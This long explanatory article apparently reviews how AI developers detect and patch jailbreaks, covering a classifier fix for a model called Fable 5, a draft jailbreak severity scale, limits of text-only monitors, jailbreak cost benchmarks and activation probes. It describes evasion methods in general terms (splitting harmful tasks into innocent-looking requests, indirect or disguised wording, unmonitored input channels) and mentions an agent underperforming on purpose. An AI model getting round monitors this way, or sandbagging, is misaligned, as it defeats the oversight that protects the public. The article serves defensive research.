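The jailbreak looks minor on the evidence made public. The most useful evidence is Anthropic's comparison with other models, since outsiders with access to those models can check it. It strongly suggests that the results Amazon obtained were not dangerous in themselves, but it can't rule out that the same technique would have produced something worse with more effort. The government's claim was more serious, but when members of Congress asked Kessler about the analysis behind it, he referred to the work of another part of the department and gave no findings.

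### The new classifier and the safety margin

Anthropic patched the safeguards anyway. Working with the government, it trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report and hand such requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

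On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the directive. Anthropic spent those weeks negotiating as well as retraining, so we can't tell from this case how quickly a developer could patch a classifier on its own.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's use of a safety margin helps explain why. Imagine all requests about cybersecurity arranged in a line from harmless to dangerous. A draft that Anthropic published soon after Fable 5 returned divides this line into four parts:

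- benign uses, such as debugging, or studying for a security certificate
- low-risk dual uses, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find
- high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, which professionals do when a client hires them to test its defences
- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid

Anthropic wants to block the last two groups. The safety margin also blocks many low-risk uses and some benign ones. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Understanding AI wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, published the week of the launch, that the model's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

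When Anthropic's classifier blocks a wide margin of requests as a precaution, a jailbreak can succeed without doing harm, because the request it gets through may lie within that margin. Anthropic says all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June, including Amazon's, fell within the margin. More serious jailbreaks, whether narrow or universal, reach dangerous behaviour beyond it.

By this account, Anthropic retrained its classifier to block work that the company considered harmless. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would hurt defenders, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she wrote that it had. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so when the classifier flags their defensive work, they have to use a weaker model. She would keep some guardrails and remove the ones that defenders are most likely to set off.

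Patching a hole in the margin can still make sense, because the developer can't rule out that a technique that gets through the margin today will reach something dangerous after more work. The case for patching is weaker if the patch blocks many more harmless requests, and Anthropic gave no figure for that increase.

### Rating a jailbreak

The two sides had no agreed way to describe how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic has since been working on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on four scores, which the draft calls axes:

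| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

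The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Reviewers can raise it but not lower it. They might raise it if no quick fix exists, or if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, even if the method is unreliable. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell. A jailbreak that led a model to find this flaw in December 2021 would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. A jailbreak that produced the same behaviour today would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and an attacker would gain nothing.

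The Amazon jailbreak would probably get CJS-0 too if we accept Anthropic's tests, since weaker models produced the same results. If the technique unlocked Mythos 5's full abilities, the capability gain would be high. The scale would not have settled the dispute, but it would have made clear that both sides needed to compare Fable 5's output with other models'. The scale also leaves open which tools to compare with, and a developer has an interest in choosing strong ones.

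Before Anthropic's draft appeared, Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed four axes for rating jailbreaks in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). Three of them have close counterparts in Anthropic's draft. These are how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the results are, and how many people could obtain or reproduce it. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak lasts for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out on its own. Anthropic's draft doesn't score depth separately, but doing so seems useful because a serious cyberattack usually takes many steps.

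Hayum also wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to collect jailbreak reports, reproduce the jailbreaks with variants, and test them on models from across the industry. An outside body could then notice when several developers needed the same patch, and a developer would no longer be the only judge of how serious its own failure was.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks, modelled on CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for ordinary software vulnerabilities. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the scale grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which resemble three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft.

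A rating is useful only if it changes what the developer does. Anthropic says it would start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirmed that a jailbreak was among the most severe, such as one that attackers were already using to cripple banks or power grids. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

### A patch in the other direction

A developer can also patch a classifier that blocks too much. Anthropic knowingly launched Fable 5 with a biology classifier that was far too broad, because refining it first would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

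The 7 August update, which cut biology-related handovers by about 85 per cent, followed much the same cycle as a jailbreak patch. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier to match. The update most helped clinicians and people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so professional biologists still couldn't use Fable 5 for much of their research.

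Unlike raising the threshold, retraining can reduce false positives without letting more dangerous requests through. Anthropic says it verified that the new version would still generally catch harmful and dual-use requests, but it published no miss rates for either version. We know how much convenience users gained, but not whether the patch made the system less safe.

It is harder to notice when a patch blocks too little than when it blocks too much, because users complain about overblocking the same day. People who benefit from underblocking have good reason not to report it, so the developer has to find the misses through its own testing and records.

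### What a patch leaves in place

On 1 July, the underlying model could still do everything it could do on 9 June. The patch had only made some of those abilities much harder to reach by one route. Anyone who found another way past the classifiers, or stole the weights, would have access to the same model.

The figure of over 99 per cent also applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. Other techniques, and altered versions of this one, may succeed more often. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, the patched guardrail stopped altered attacks less reliably than familiar ones. Even if an altered attack works only 3 per cent of the time, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But the 97 or so failures would give the developer many chances to notice, so a patch protects much better when someone also watches for accounts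 that repeatedly trigger the classifier.

New attacks can also appear faster than patches. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published a stronger automated method of finding jailbreaks in February 2026. In April, the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. It also found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days, though Anthropic maintained at the end of June that nobody had found a universal one. Because these testers report what they find, developers can start on a patch before criminals use the jailbreak, but they lose that head start if a criminal finds it first.

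Retraining the classifier is least effective when a harmful request and a harmless one look the same. A security professional testing a client's network and a criminal breaking into it may send identical prompts, though only the professional has permission. A classifier that sees only the prompts can't learn to tell the two apart, however many examples it is trained on. The developer has to block both, allow both, or find out who is asking.

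## What does a monitor that sees only text miss?

Retraining can correct a guardrail model that has learned the wrong rule, but it can't supply information that the text doesn't contain.

### Identical requests from different people

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, uses an exact limit on what any monitor can achieve from a single exchange. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the harmful cases that a monitor catches and the harmless cases that it lets through. However capable the monitor is,

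balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + 1/2 × TV

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the harmful and harmless texts differ as groups. It is 0 if both groups contain the same texts in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no text in common. If criminals and security professionals sent the same prompts in the same proportions, TV would be 0, and a classifier that blocked 80 per cent of the criminals' prompts would also block 80 per cent of the professionals'.

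Benchmarks tend to leave out dual-use requests because nobody can label them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which reports FAR.AI's tests of frontier models' safeguards, gives the example of someone asking how to get a gun to shoot a crowd. Without the stated reason, this is an ordinary question about getting a gun, so FAR.AI kept such requests out of its more technical test set. A good score on that set is therefore little evidence that a model's safeguards handle dual-use requests well.

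*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a guard that never makes a mistake can exist only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can determine for any output whether it breaks the policy. A ban on all code that would ever do harm isn't decidable. This limit is more abstract than Xu's and matters less in practice, because the proof doesn't rule out perfect guards for outputs of limited length and sets no minimum for the average error rate.

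### Harm spread over several requests

An attacker can also split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. Among other questions, he had asked ChatGPT whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, a question no classifier could reasonably block.

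The team tested this method on 50 multiple-choice biology questions that were too hard for small open-weight models and that safety-trained models usually refused. Asked directly, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3 per cent of the time, because it refused almost every question. When the team split the questions up, they got the right answer 50.6 per cent of the time, compared with at most 18.7 per cent for the ordinary jailbreaks they tried. Some of the right answers will have been lucky guesses, and answering an exam question is much easier than making a weapon. Classifiers that judged each request separately were worse at detecting the split requests than the jailbreaks.

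Brown and colleagues suggest tracking each user's requests over time and blocking the user once enough evidence accumulates. This requires the developer to keep records of conversations, and an attacker can get around it by using several accounts.

If all the requests come in one conversation, a monitor can read them together. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, models that use tools such as email on a user's behalf. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored a harmful transcript of this kind higher than a harmless one about 95 per cent of the time.

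However, the monitors often raised the alarm at the wrong moment. Pramod and colleagues counted an alarm as timely only if it came after the agent's first harmful step and before the attacker's goal was achieved. By this measure, every monitor did poorly on split-up tasks. If the alarm comes after the agent has emailed stolen passwords to the attacker, blocking the conversation won't get the passwords back.

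### Text that the guardrail model misreads

A frontier model can often understand disguised text that a much smaller guardrail model can't. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) distinguishes capability failures, where the guardrail doesn't understand such text, from policy failures, where it understands the text but doesn't block it. Retraining could correct a policy failure, but training on more verdicts won't fix a capability failure. Two guardrails blocked at most 2 in 100 heavily disguised prompts, and the tests could not establish that either had understood any of them. Both showed policy failures with one lighter disguise.

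Sometimes the guardrail never receives the harmful content. For example, a text-only classifier can't read a request written inside a picture. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a text classifier gave the same output for 300 inputs, from plainly harmful to plainly innocent, when they reached the main model through a channel the classifier didn't receive. The developer can close this gap by checking that channel too.

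A guardrail can miss a harmful request even in undisguised English if the wording is indirect. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) prepared each of 647 harmful requests in three versions with the same aim, ranging from indirect to blunt. Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 had eight chances to answer each version. It answered 12 of the blunt versions at least once, compared with 340 of the indirect ones. Karne then ran four guardrail models on the same requests, with thresholds that flagged 1 per cent of harmless prompts. The table shows their recall on the indirect versions.

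| Guardrail model | Weights | Recall on requests Gemma refused | Recall on requests Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 120 billion | 63% | 55% |

All four guardrail models did worse on the requests that Gemma answered, where a monitor matters most. Refusal training and guardrail models therefore tend to fail on the same requests. According to Karne, this is because both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm.

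Retraining fixed much of this. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests, each worded in several ways, and its recall on new requests that Gemma answered rose from 24 to 89 per cent. But training on harmless prompts that look harmful, a common remedy for overblocking, made the guardrail discount indirect phrasing and erased its gains on other benchmarks. A developer who patches a classifier to block less should therefore check that it still catches indirect requests.

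### Between the input and the output

Text monitors also can't see how the frontier model arrived at its answer. If an AI agent writes poor code, it may have done its best or underperformed on purpose, and the code could be identical in both cases. Xu points out that deliberate underperformance is a difference between two runs of a model, so a monitor can't reliably detect it from one transcript.

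The information that a text monitor misses could also help against misuse. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a post about tests run in early 2025, reports that models often answer questions that they classify as harmful when asked to judge them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts and behaviour conflicted on about 30 per cent of prompts, and Mistral Large's on more than half. A model may therefore recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it, while a separate guardrail has to judge the request from its text alone.

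A developer can recover part of this information by monitoring the reasoning that many models write before answering. Timm and colleagues recommend this because the reasoning may reveal a harmful answer even when the answer is encoded or translated. They also recommend reading activations, although the probes in Karne's test missed many of the indirect requests that the guardrail models missed.

### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

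Published benchmarks can overstate how well guardrail models work. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guardrails on 1,445 prompts, including 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard was the most accurate overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0 per cent on the public prompts to 33.8 per cent on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

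Young suspects that some guardrails had been trained on the public prompts. Part of the drop may also reflect harder questions, since many of the new prompts presented a harmful aim as business or research. Granite Guardian was one of two guardrails that sometimes wrote harmful content instead of returning a verdict.

Artificial Analysis tested specialist guardrails, moderation services and two general models on 7,232 prompts from three public collections, focusing on the trade-off between catching unsafe prompts and blocking safe ones. One collection includes 250 harmless prompts with words that often appear in harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Some models caught more of the unsafe prompts but also blocked more of the safe ones. All three collections date from 2023 or 2024, so the guardrails may have been trained on these prompts too. NVIDIA, the partner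 in the comparison, makes several of the guardrails tested.

### Does a better monitor have to be a bigger one?

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* argues that detecting misuse depends mainly on a model's general capability. Its title refers to the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. Researchers at CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, compared five specialised monitoring products with general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. They simply asked the general models to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. The prompts included 990 direct ones and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions of them.

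The general models did better overall. Some of the specialised products flagged anything that looked like a jailbreak, even if it only asked for a hot chocolate recipe, but missed a plain question about making a bomb.

The comparison probably favored the general models, since some of the products were designed to detect jailbreaks, not harmful content. One commenter on the post also noted that general models often wrongly flag requests as harmful, and that the harmless prompts in the test may have been too obviously harmless to reveal this.

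Other evidence suggests size is only part of the explanation. In Karne's test, the largest guardrail did best, but WildGuard came close with about a seventeenth of the weights, and Llama Guard 3, which is slightly larger than WildGuard, did far worse. Another commenter, who had worked on a study of layered safeguards, reported that general models with a few examples in their instructions beat specialised guardrails of similar size.

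Clear instructions can matter more than capability. Xu asked nine models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, to detect when an assistant had given out another customer's data. In the easiest cases, the leaked item was obviously the wrong kind of data, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program got all of these right, but the models' balanced accuracy averaged only 60.9 per cent (guessing would score 50). More capable models did not do clearly better, though nine models are too few to reveal anything but a large effect. When Xu told the models to check whether the value was the right kind of data, their average rose from 58.9 to 83.8 per cent.

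A guardrail's capability probably matters most when understanding a text takes specialist knowledge or decoding. Anthropic's larger classifiers, for example, made fewer mistakes on advanced chemistry. For most other requests, a small guardrail with good training data may be enough. But if frontier models keep improving while guardrails stay the same size, there will be more text that only the frontier model can understand.

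Having a frontier model check every request it receives would roughly double the computing required. CeSIA's researchers guess that a smaller model from the same family would add only about 10 per cent, but they haven't tested this. The extra computing is a good reason to keep the first check small, as OpenAI does for biology.

### The price of a jailbreak

A monitor can be useful without being perfect. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that his team broke the safeguards of every frontier model it tested, but that the work had become significantly harder. Defenders of guardrail models argue that this is enough if an attack takes a lot of effort to find and the developer can patch it quickly.

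FAR.AI's leaderboard estimates that cost. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 that an expert chose. They tried the attacks on harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the requests in one area. The table gives the July 2026 results.

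| Model | Universal jailbreaks (of 1,000 random attacks) | Universal jailbreaks (of 500 expert attacks) | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates the attacker's cost for Grok 4.5 at as low as $24 in the cyber area. The estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices.

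The leaderboard tests each company's safeguards as a whole, so we can't tell how much the guardrail models contributed. It also leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can work better against strong safeguards. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, although the UK AI Security Institute had found one within six hours in April. OpenAI may have fixed that weakness since then, or the institute may have used a method that isn't on FAR.AI's list.

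Newer models still differ widely in how often jailbreaks succeed. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4 per cent chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7 per cent chance against Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and about 12 on Gemini 4 Neon.

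These differences weaken the case for relying on cost to deter attackers, because an attacker who finds one model too expensive to break can switch to another. Nor would $14,000 deter a government or a large criminal group. The argument is strongest for a reusable jailbreak that the developer is likely to notice, since a patch forces the attacker to pay for a new one. It is much weaker for a task split into ordinary-looking requests, because the developer may never learn of the attack.

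## How does a probe read a model's internal computations?

A probe learns which patterns in a frontier model's activations tend to go with harmful conversations. By the time the frontier model answers, it has already worked out much of the text's meaning, and its activations contain the results. The probe can use those results, whereas a guardrail model has to work out the meaning from scratch.

### From activations to a probability

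To build a probe, a developer first chooses a layer of the frontier model. We can call each token's activations at that layer h. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion weights, h contains 8,192 numbers. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, has one weight for each of these numbers plus a single extra number, b. It computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

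Here w is the list of weights, and w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid turns the total into a probability. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, large positive totals come close to 1, and large negative ones come close to 0.

Suppose h had only three numbers, 1.5, 0.2 and 0.4, and the probe's weights were 2, −1 and 0.5, with b equal to −1. Then w·h is 3 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 3. Adding b gives 2, and sigmoid(2) is about 0.88, so the probe's estimated probability of harm is about 88 per cent.

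To find w and b, the developer runs labelled conversations through the frontier model and saves the activations. Training then adjusts w and b to reduce binary cross-entropy, the same penalty that Anthropic used for its output classifier, while the frontier model's weights stay fixed. Each adjustment subtracts a small multiple of (p − y) × h from w and the same multiple of (p − y) from b, where y is 1 for a harmful conversation and 0 for a harmless one. If the conversation in the example was harmless, p − y is 0.88. With a multiple of 0.5, w becomes about (1.34, −1.09, 0.32), b becomes −1.44, and the probability for the same token falls from 0.88 to 0.62. Training repeats this adjustment over many conversations.

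Developers usually have far more harmless conversations than harmful ones to train a probe on. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether training on all the harmless examples helps. With only one to ten examples of spam, probes trained with 1,750 ordinary emails did better on average than probes trained on equal numbers of spam and ordinary emails. With 50 or more examples of spam, the advantage nearly disappeared. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, so harder concepts may need more examples.

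The usual explanation for why such a simple formula works is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent many concepts as directions in the space of activations. If harmfulness is one of these concepts, w·h measures how far an activation points in its direction. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) cites growing evidence that some concepts don't have this form. Its probe adds terms that multiply the activation numbers together, so that it can respond to combinations of signals. To save computing, the probe can skip these terms when the linear score is already clear. On some models, the extra terms improved accuracy on particular categories of harmful prompts by up to 10 per cent. Probes can also be much larger than this. One of those in *Telling FIBS* (2026) is a small neural network that reads activations across many tokens and layers.

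### Combining the scores of many tokens

A label usually applies to a whole conversation, but a probe can score every token in it, so the developer needs a rule for combining the scores. For example, suppose the five words in the harmless question "Did anthrax really kill cows" have scores (w·h + b) of −3, 5, −2, 1 and −2. The table shows four ways to combine them.

| Rule | Combined score | Probability of harm |
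|---|---|---|
| Last token only | −2 | 12% |
| Mean of all tokens | −0.2 | 45% |
| Learned attention | 2.5 | 92% |
| Maximum | 5 | 99% |

The maximum causes a false alarm here because it depends on a single word. When the model processed "anthrax", it had not yet read the rest of the question. The last token's activation can draw on the whole question, but in a long conversation it may contain little trace of something harmful said much earlier.

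Learned attention is a weighted average in which the probe learns how much each token should count. It has a second list of weights, q, and gives token j a share of

a(j) = exp(q·h(j)) / the sum of exp(q·h(k)) over all tokens k

In the example, I assume q·h is 2 for "anthrax", 1 for "kill" and 0 for the other words. "Anthrax" then gets 56 per cent of the weight and raises the average to 2.5.

A linear probe gives the same mean score whether the developer averages the activations and scores the result or scores each token and averages the scores. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the second method, which also lets developers colour each word by its score to see what set off an alarm.

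### Why a probe costs so little

A probe that multiplies 8,192 pairs of numbers and adds up the results uses about 16,000 operations per token. A language model uses roughly two operations per weight for each token, so a guardrail model with 8 billion weights uses about 16 billion, a million times as many as the probe.

Llama 3.3 70B uses about 140 billion operations per token. The guardrail model would add about 11 per cent to that computation, and the probe less than one part in eight million. These figures cover only arithmetic, not the work of moving activations to the probe. They also assume that the main model is running anyway, since running it only to probe it would take far more computation than running the guardrail model.

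Attention adds little computation to a probe. It needs a second multiplication per token, but the probe doesn't have to reprocess the conversation each time the model writes a word. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) shows that the probe only has to keep running totals of the weights and the weighted scores.

### Detecting high-stakes conversations

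In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested how much accuracy probes lose in exchange for this saving. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations in which the model's answer could have serious consequences. A patient asking for medical advice would count, even though the request isn't malicious.

GPT-4o wrote the training conversations in a range of tones, styles and languages. The team removed ambiguous conversations and any that a simple word-counting program could classify from telltale words such as "minor" or "trivial". To choose a layer, they trained probes on part of this data and tested them on the rest. Accuracy rose until about layer 30 of 80 and then slowly declined, and they chose layer 31.

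The researchers then tested the probes on about 6,500 conversations from six other collections, including medical records and attempts to provoke harmful answers. Their main measure was AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation above a randomly chosen low-stakes one. The best probes averaged more than 0.91, about as good as language models with 8 to 12 billion weights fine-tuned or prompted for the task, though the largest prompted models did better.

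The probes did worse under a strict limit on false alarms. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the best probe caught 43 per cent of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55 per cent. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

Adding just 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it markedly, and with more examples it outperformed the prompted 70-billion-weight model. But the team did not fine-tune the language models on the same examples, so we don't know which kind of monitor benefits more. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test conversations, so the probes may partly have learned to detect what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes, although people who checked the labels mostly agreed with them.

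Single words seem to cause some of the probe's mistakes. It classified a question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not when the word "emergency" was removed. Ethical-sounding language could also cause it to miss high-stakes prompts, such as those advocating "responsible money laundering".

### Comparing probes with separate classifiers

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked how large a separate classifier would have to be to match a probe. They trained both kinds of monitor on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 disguised questions and 2,500 prompts from people who had attacked Anthropic's earlier classifiers.

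The team tried three probes. The first used the mean of all the activations. The second used an exponential moving average (EMA), which updates a running score at each token by averaging it with that token's probability. It then took the highest score reached. If the running score is near 0, one token with a probability of 0.99 raises it only to about 0.5, a second to 0.74 and a third to 0.87, so the EMA probe responds more strongly to a short harmful passage than to a single word. The third probe added a question at the end of the prompt about whether the prompt contained harmful biological information, and read the activation at the final token.

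They also tried copying the main model's last layer and retraining the copy to judge prompts, a method between a probe and a full classifier. The copy reuses the computations of all the earlier layers, and retraining it leaves the main model unchanged, as with a guardrail model.

The table compares the results and gives the compute each method uses as a percentage of the main model's. Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential, so the figures for the mean and EMA probes and the retrained layer are only illustrative.

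| Method | Extra computing | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| EMA probe | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe with added question | 3% | Similar to the EMA probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Similar to a separate classifier costing 25% |

Retraining more layers did not clearly improve results. The partly retrained models fitted the training data less well than fully trained classifiers with the same test performance. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that using the larger model's activations helped the partly retrained models generalise to unfamiliar prompts.

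The team used prompts from attackers who had been targeting other classifiers on other models, so those attackers had no chance to look for prompts that fooled the probes. The team warns that probes might hold up worse under direct attack, partly because they depend on the same model the attacker is trying to manipulate.

### Why probes failed on long inputs

The mean probe's poor result points to the wider problem of finding one harmful request in a long input, such as an entire codebase. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this problem while developing probes to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks.

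They trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that mostly contained hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. The linear probe that averaged its scores missed 99 per cent of the attacks in these long prompts, and an ordinary attention probe missed 88 per cent.

Averaging a probe's scores over a long prompt can hide a harmful request. If a request of 20 tokens scores 5 per token and the 900,000 tokens around it score −2, the mean is −1.9998, almost the same as the −2 it would be without the request. Weighting tokens by attention helps, but not enough in a prompt this long. Even if each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the request receives only about 2 per cent of the total weight, compared with 98 per cent in a prompt of 500 tokens.

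The team's first remedy, MultiMax, replaces the average with maximums:

score = the sum, over heads, of the highest value of v·y(j) among all tokens j

Here y(j) is the token's activation after a small neural network has processed it. Each head has its own list of learned weights, v, so different heads can detect different signs of an attack. Extra harmless tokens can't lower a maximum, so adding them no longer hides the request.

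However, like any monitor that scores every token, MultiMax raises more false alarms on long texts. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, a prompt of 900,000 harmless tokens would have about a 59 per cent chance of setting off the monitor. To reduce these false alarms, the team's second remedy takes an attention-weighted average within every run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average. The table compares the probes with a prompted language model on long inputs.

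| Monitor | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% |

A version of MultiMax with 20 heads missed none of the attacks but flagged 82 per cent of the harmless inputs. Training on long inputs also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much, because the activations of long prompts don't all fit in the chips' memory at once. The windowed probe did almost as well after training only on short prompts.

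The team also used AlphaEvolve to try about 2,500 probe designs. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite programs and keeps the best versions. Both designs the team selected from this search used maximums much as MultiMax does.

The windowed probe still missed 26 per cent of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, and 42 per cent of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. The study also covered only what users send, not what the model writes. Even so, Google has used the study's findings in probes that now monitor Gemini in public use.

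### Reducing false alarms from single words

Rules that rely on the highest scores make a probe sensitive to alarming words. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), linear probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this problem by requiring more evidence before the probe flags harm. They started from the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which averages scores over the latest 16 tokens and gives the highest averages the most weight in training. They instead took the mean of the eight highest averages, so one spike counts for much less. The 16-token windows overlap, so a single harmful passage of a sentence or two can still supply all eight. During training, they also penalised uneven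 scores in harmless conversations.

At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, this raised recall by about 36 per cent relative to strong earlier probes. A probe that had caught half of the harmful conversations, for example, would now catch about 68 per cent. The gains were much smaller on McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes collections. Conversations there averaged about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the weapons-related ones, so there was less evidence to combine.

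Each layer computes changes and adds them to the token's running list of numbers. He and colleagues also found that probes that read these changes did better than probes that read the running list itself, which is the more common choice.

### Using another model's activations to read text

All the probes described so far read the activations of the model they monitor. A developer can also pass the text through a separate small model and classify that model's activations. People sometimes call both methods probing, but only the first needs access to the frontier model's internals.

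*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SIREN, a monitor of the second kind. The team trained a linear probe at every layer of a small open-weight model, with a penalty that pushed most of the probe's weights towards zero. They kept the activation numbers that still had large weights, gave more importance to the layers whose probes had worked best, and trained a small neural network on the combined numbers. The version built on Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion weights, added only 14 million trainable weights.

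That version had an average F1 score of 86.7 across seven benchmarks, compared with 83.4 for Qwen3Guard, a guardrail model built from the same small model. F1 combines recall and the share of flags that are correct into one score out of 100. SIREN had an advantage because it had trained on other examples from the same seven benchmarks. But it also beat the guardrail models on a collection of model reasoning it had not trained on, which is better evidence that the method works.

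Part of the improvement came from using the intermediate layers. Probes on the middle layers were more accurate than probes on the last layer, which is used to predict the next token. Combining the layers raised the score by about another eight points.

Jiao and colleagues estimate that guardrail models need about four times as much computation as SIREN because they generate their verdicts token by token. The saving should shrink for long texts, where processing the input takes most of the computation. SIREN still has to run its small model on every text. A model with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly half a million times as many as a linear probe adds to a frontier model that is already running.

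SIREN needs only the text, so a company that rents a frontier model can use it. But like guardrail models, it can miss harmful text disguised in ways that a small model can't understand.

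## Do probes catch what text classifiers miss?

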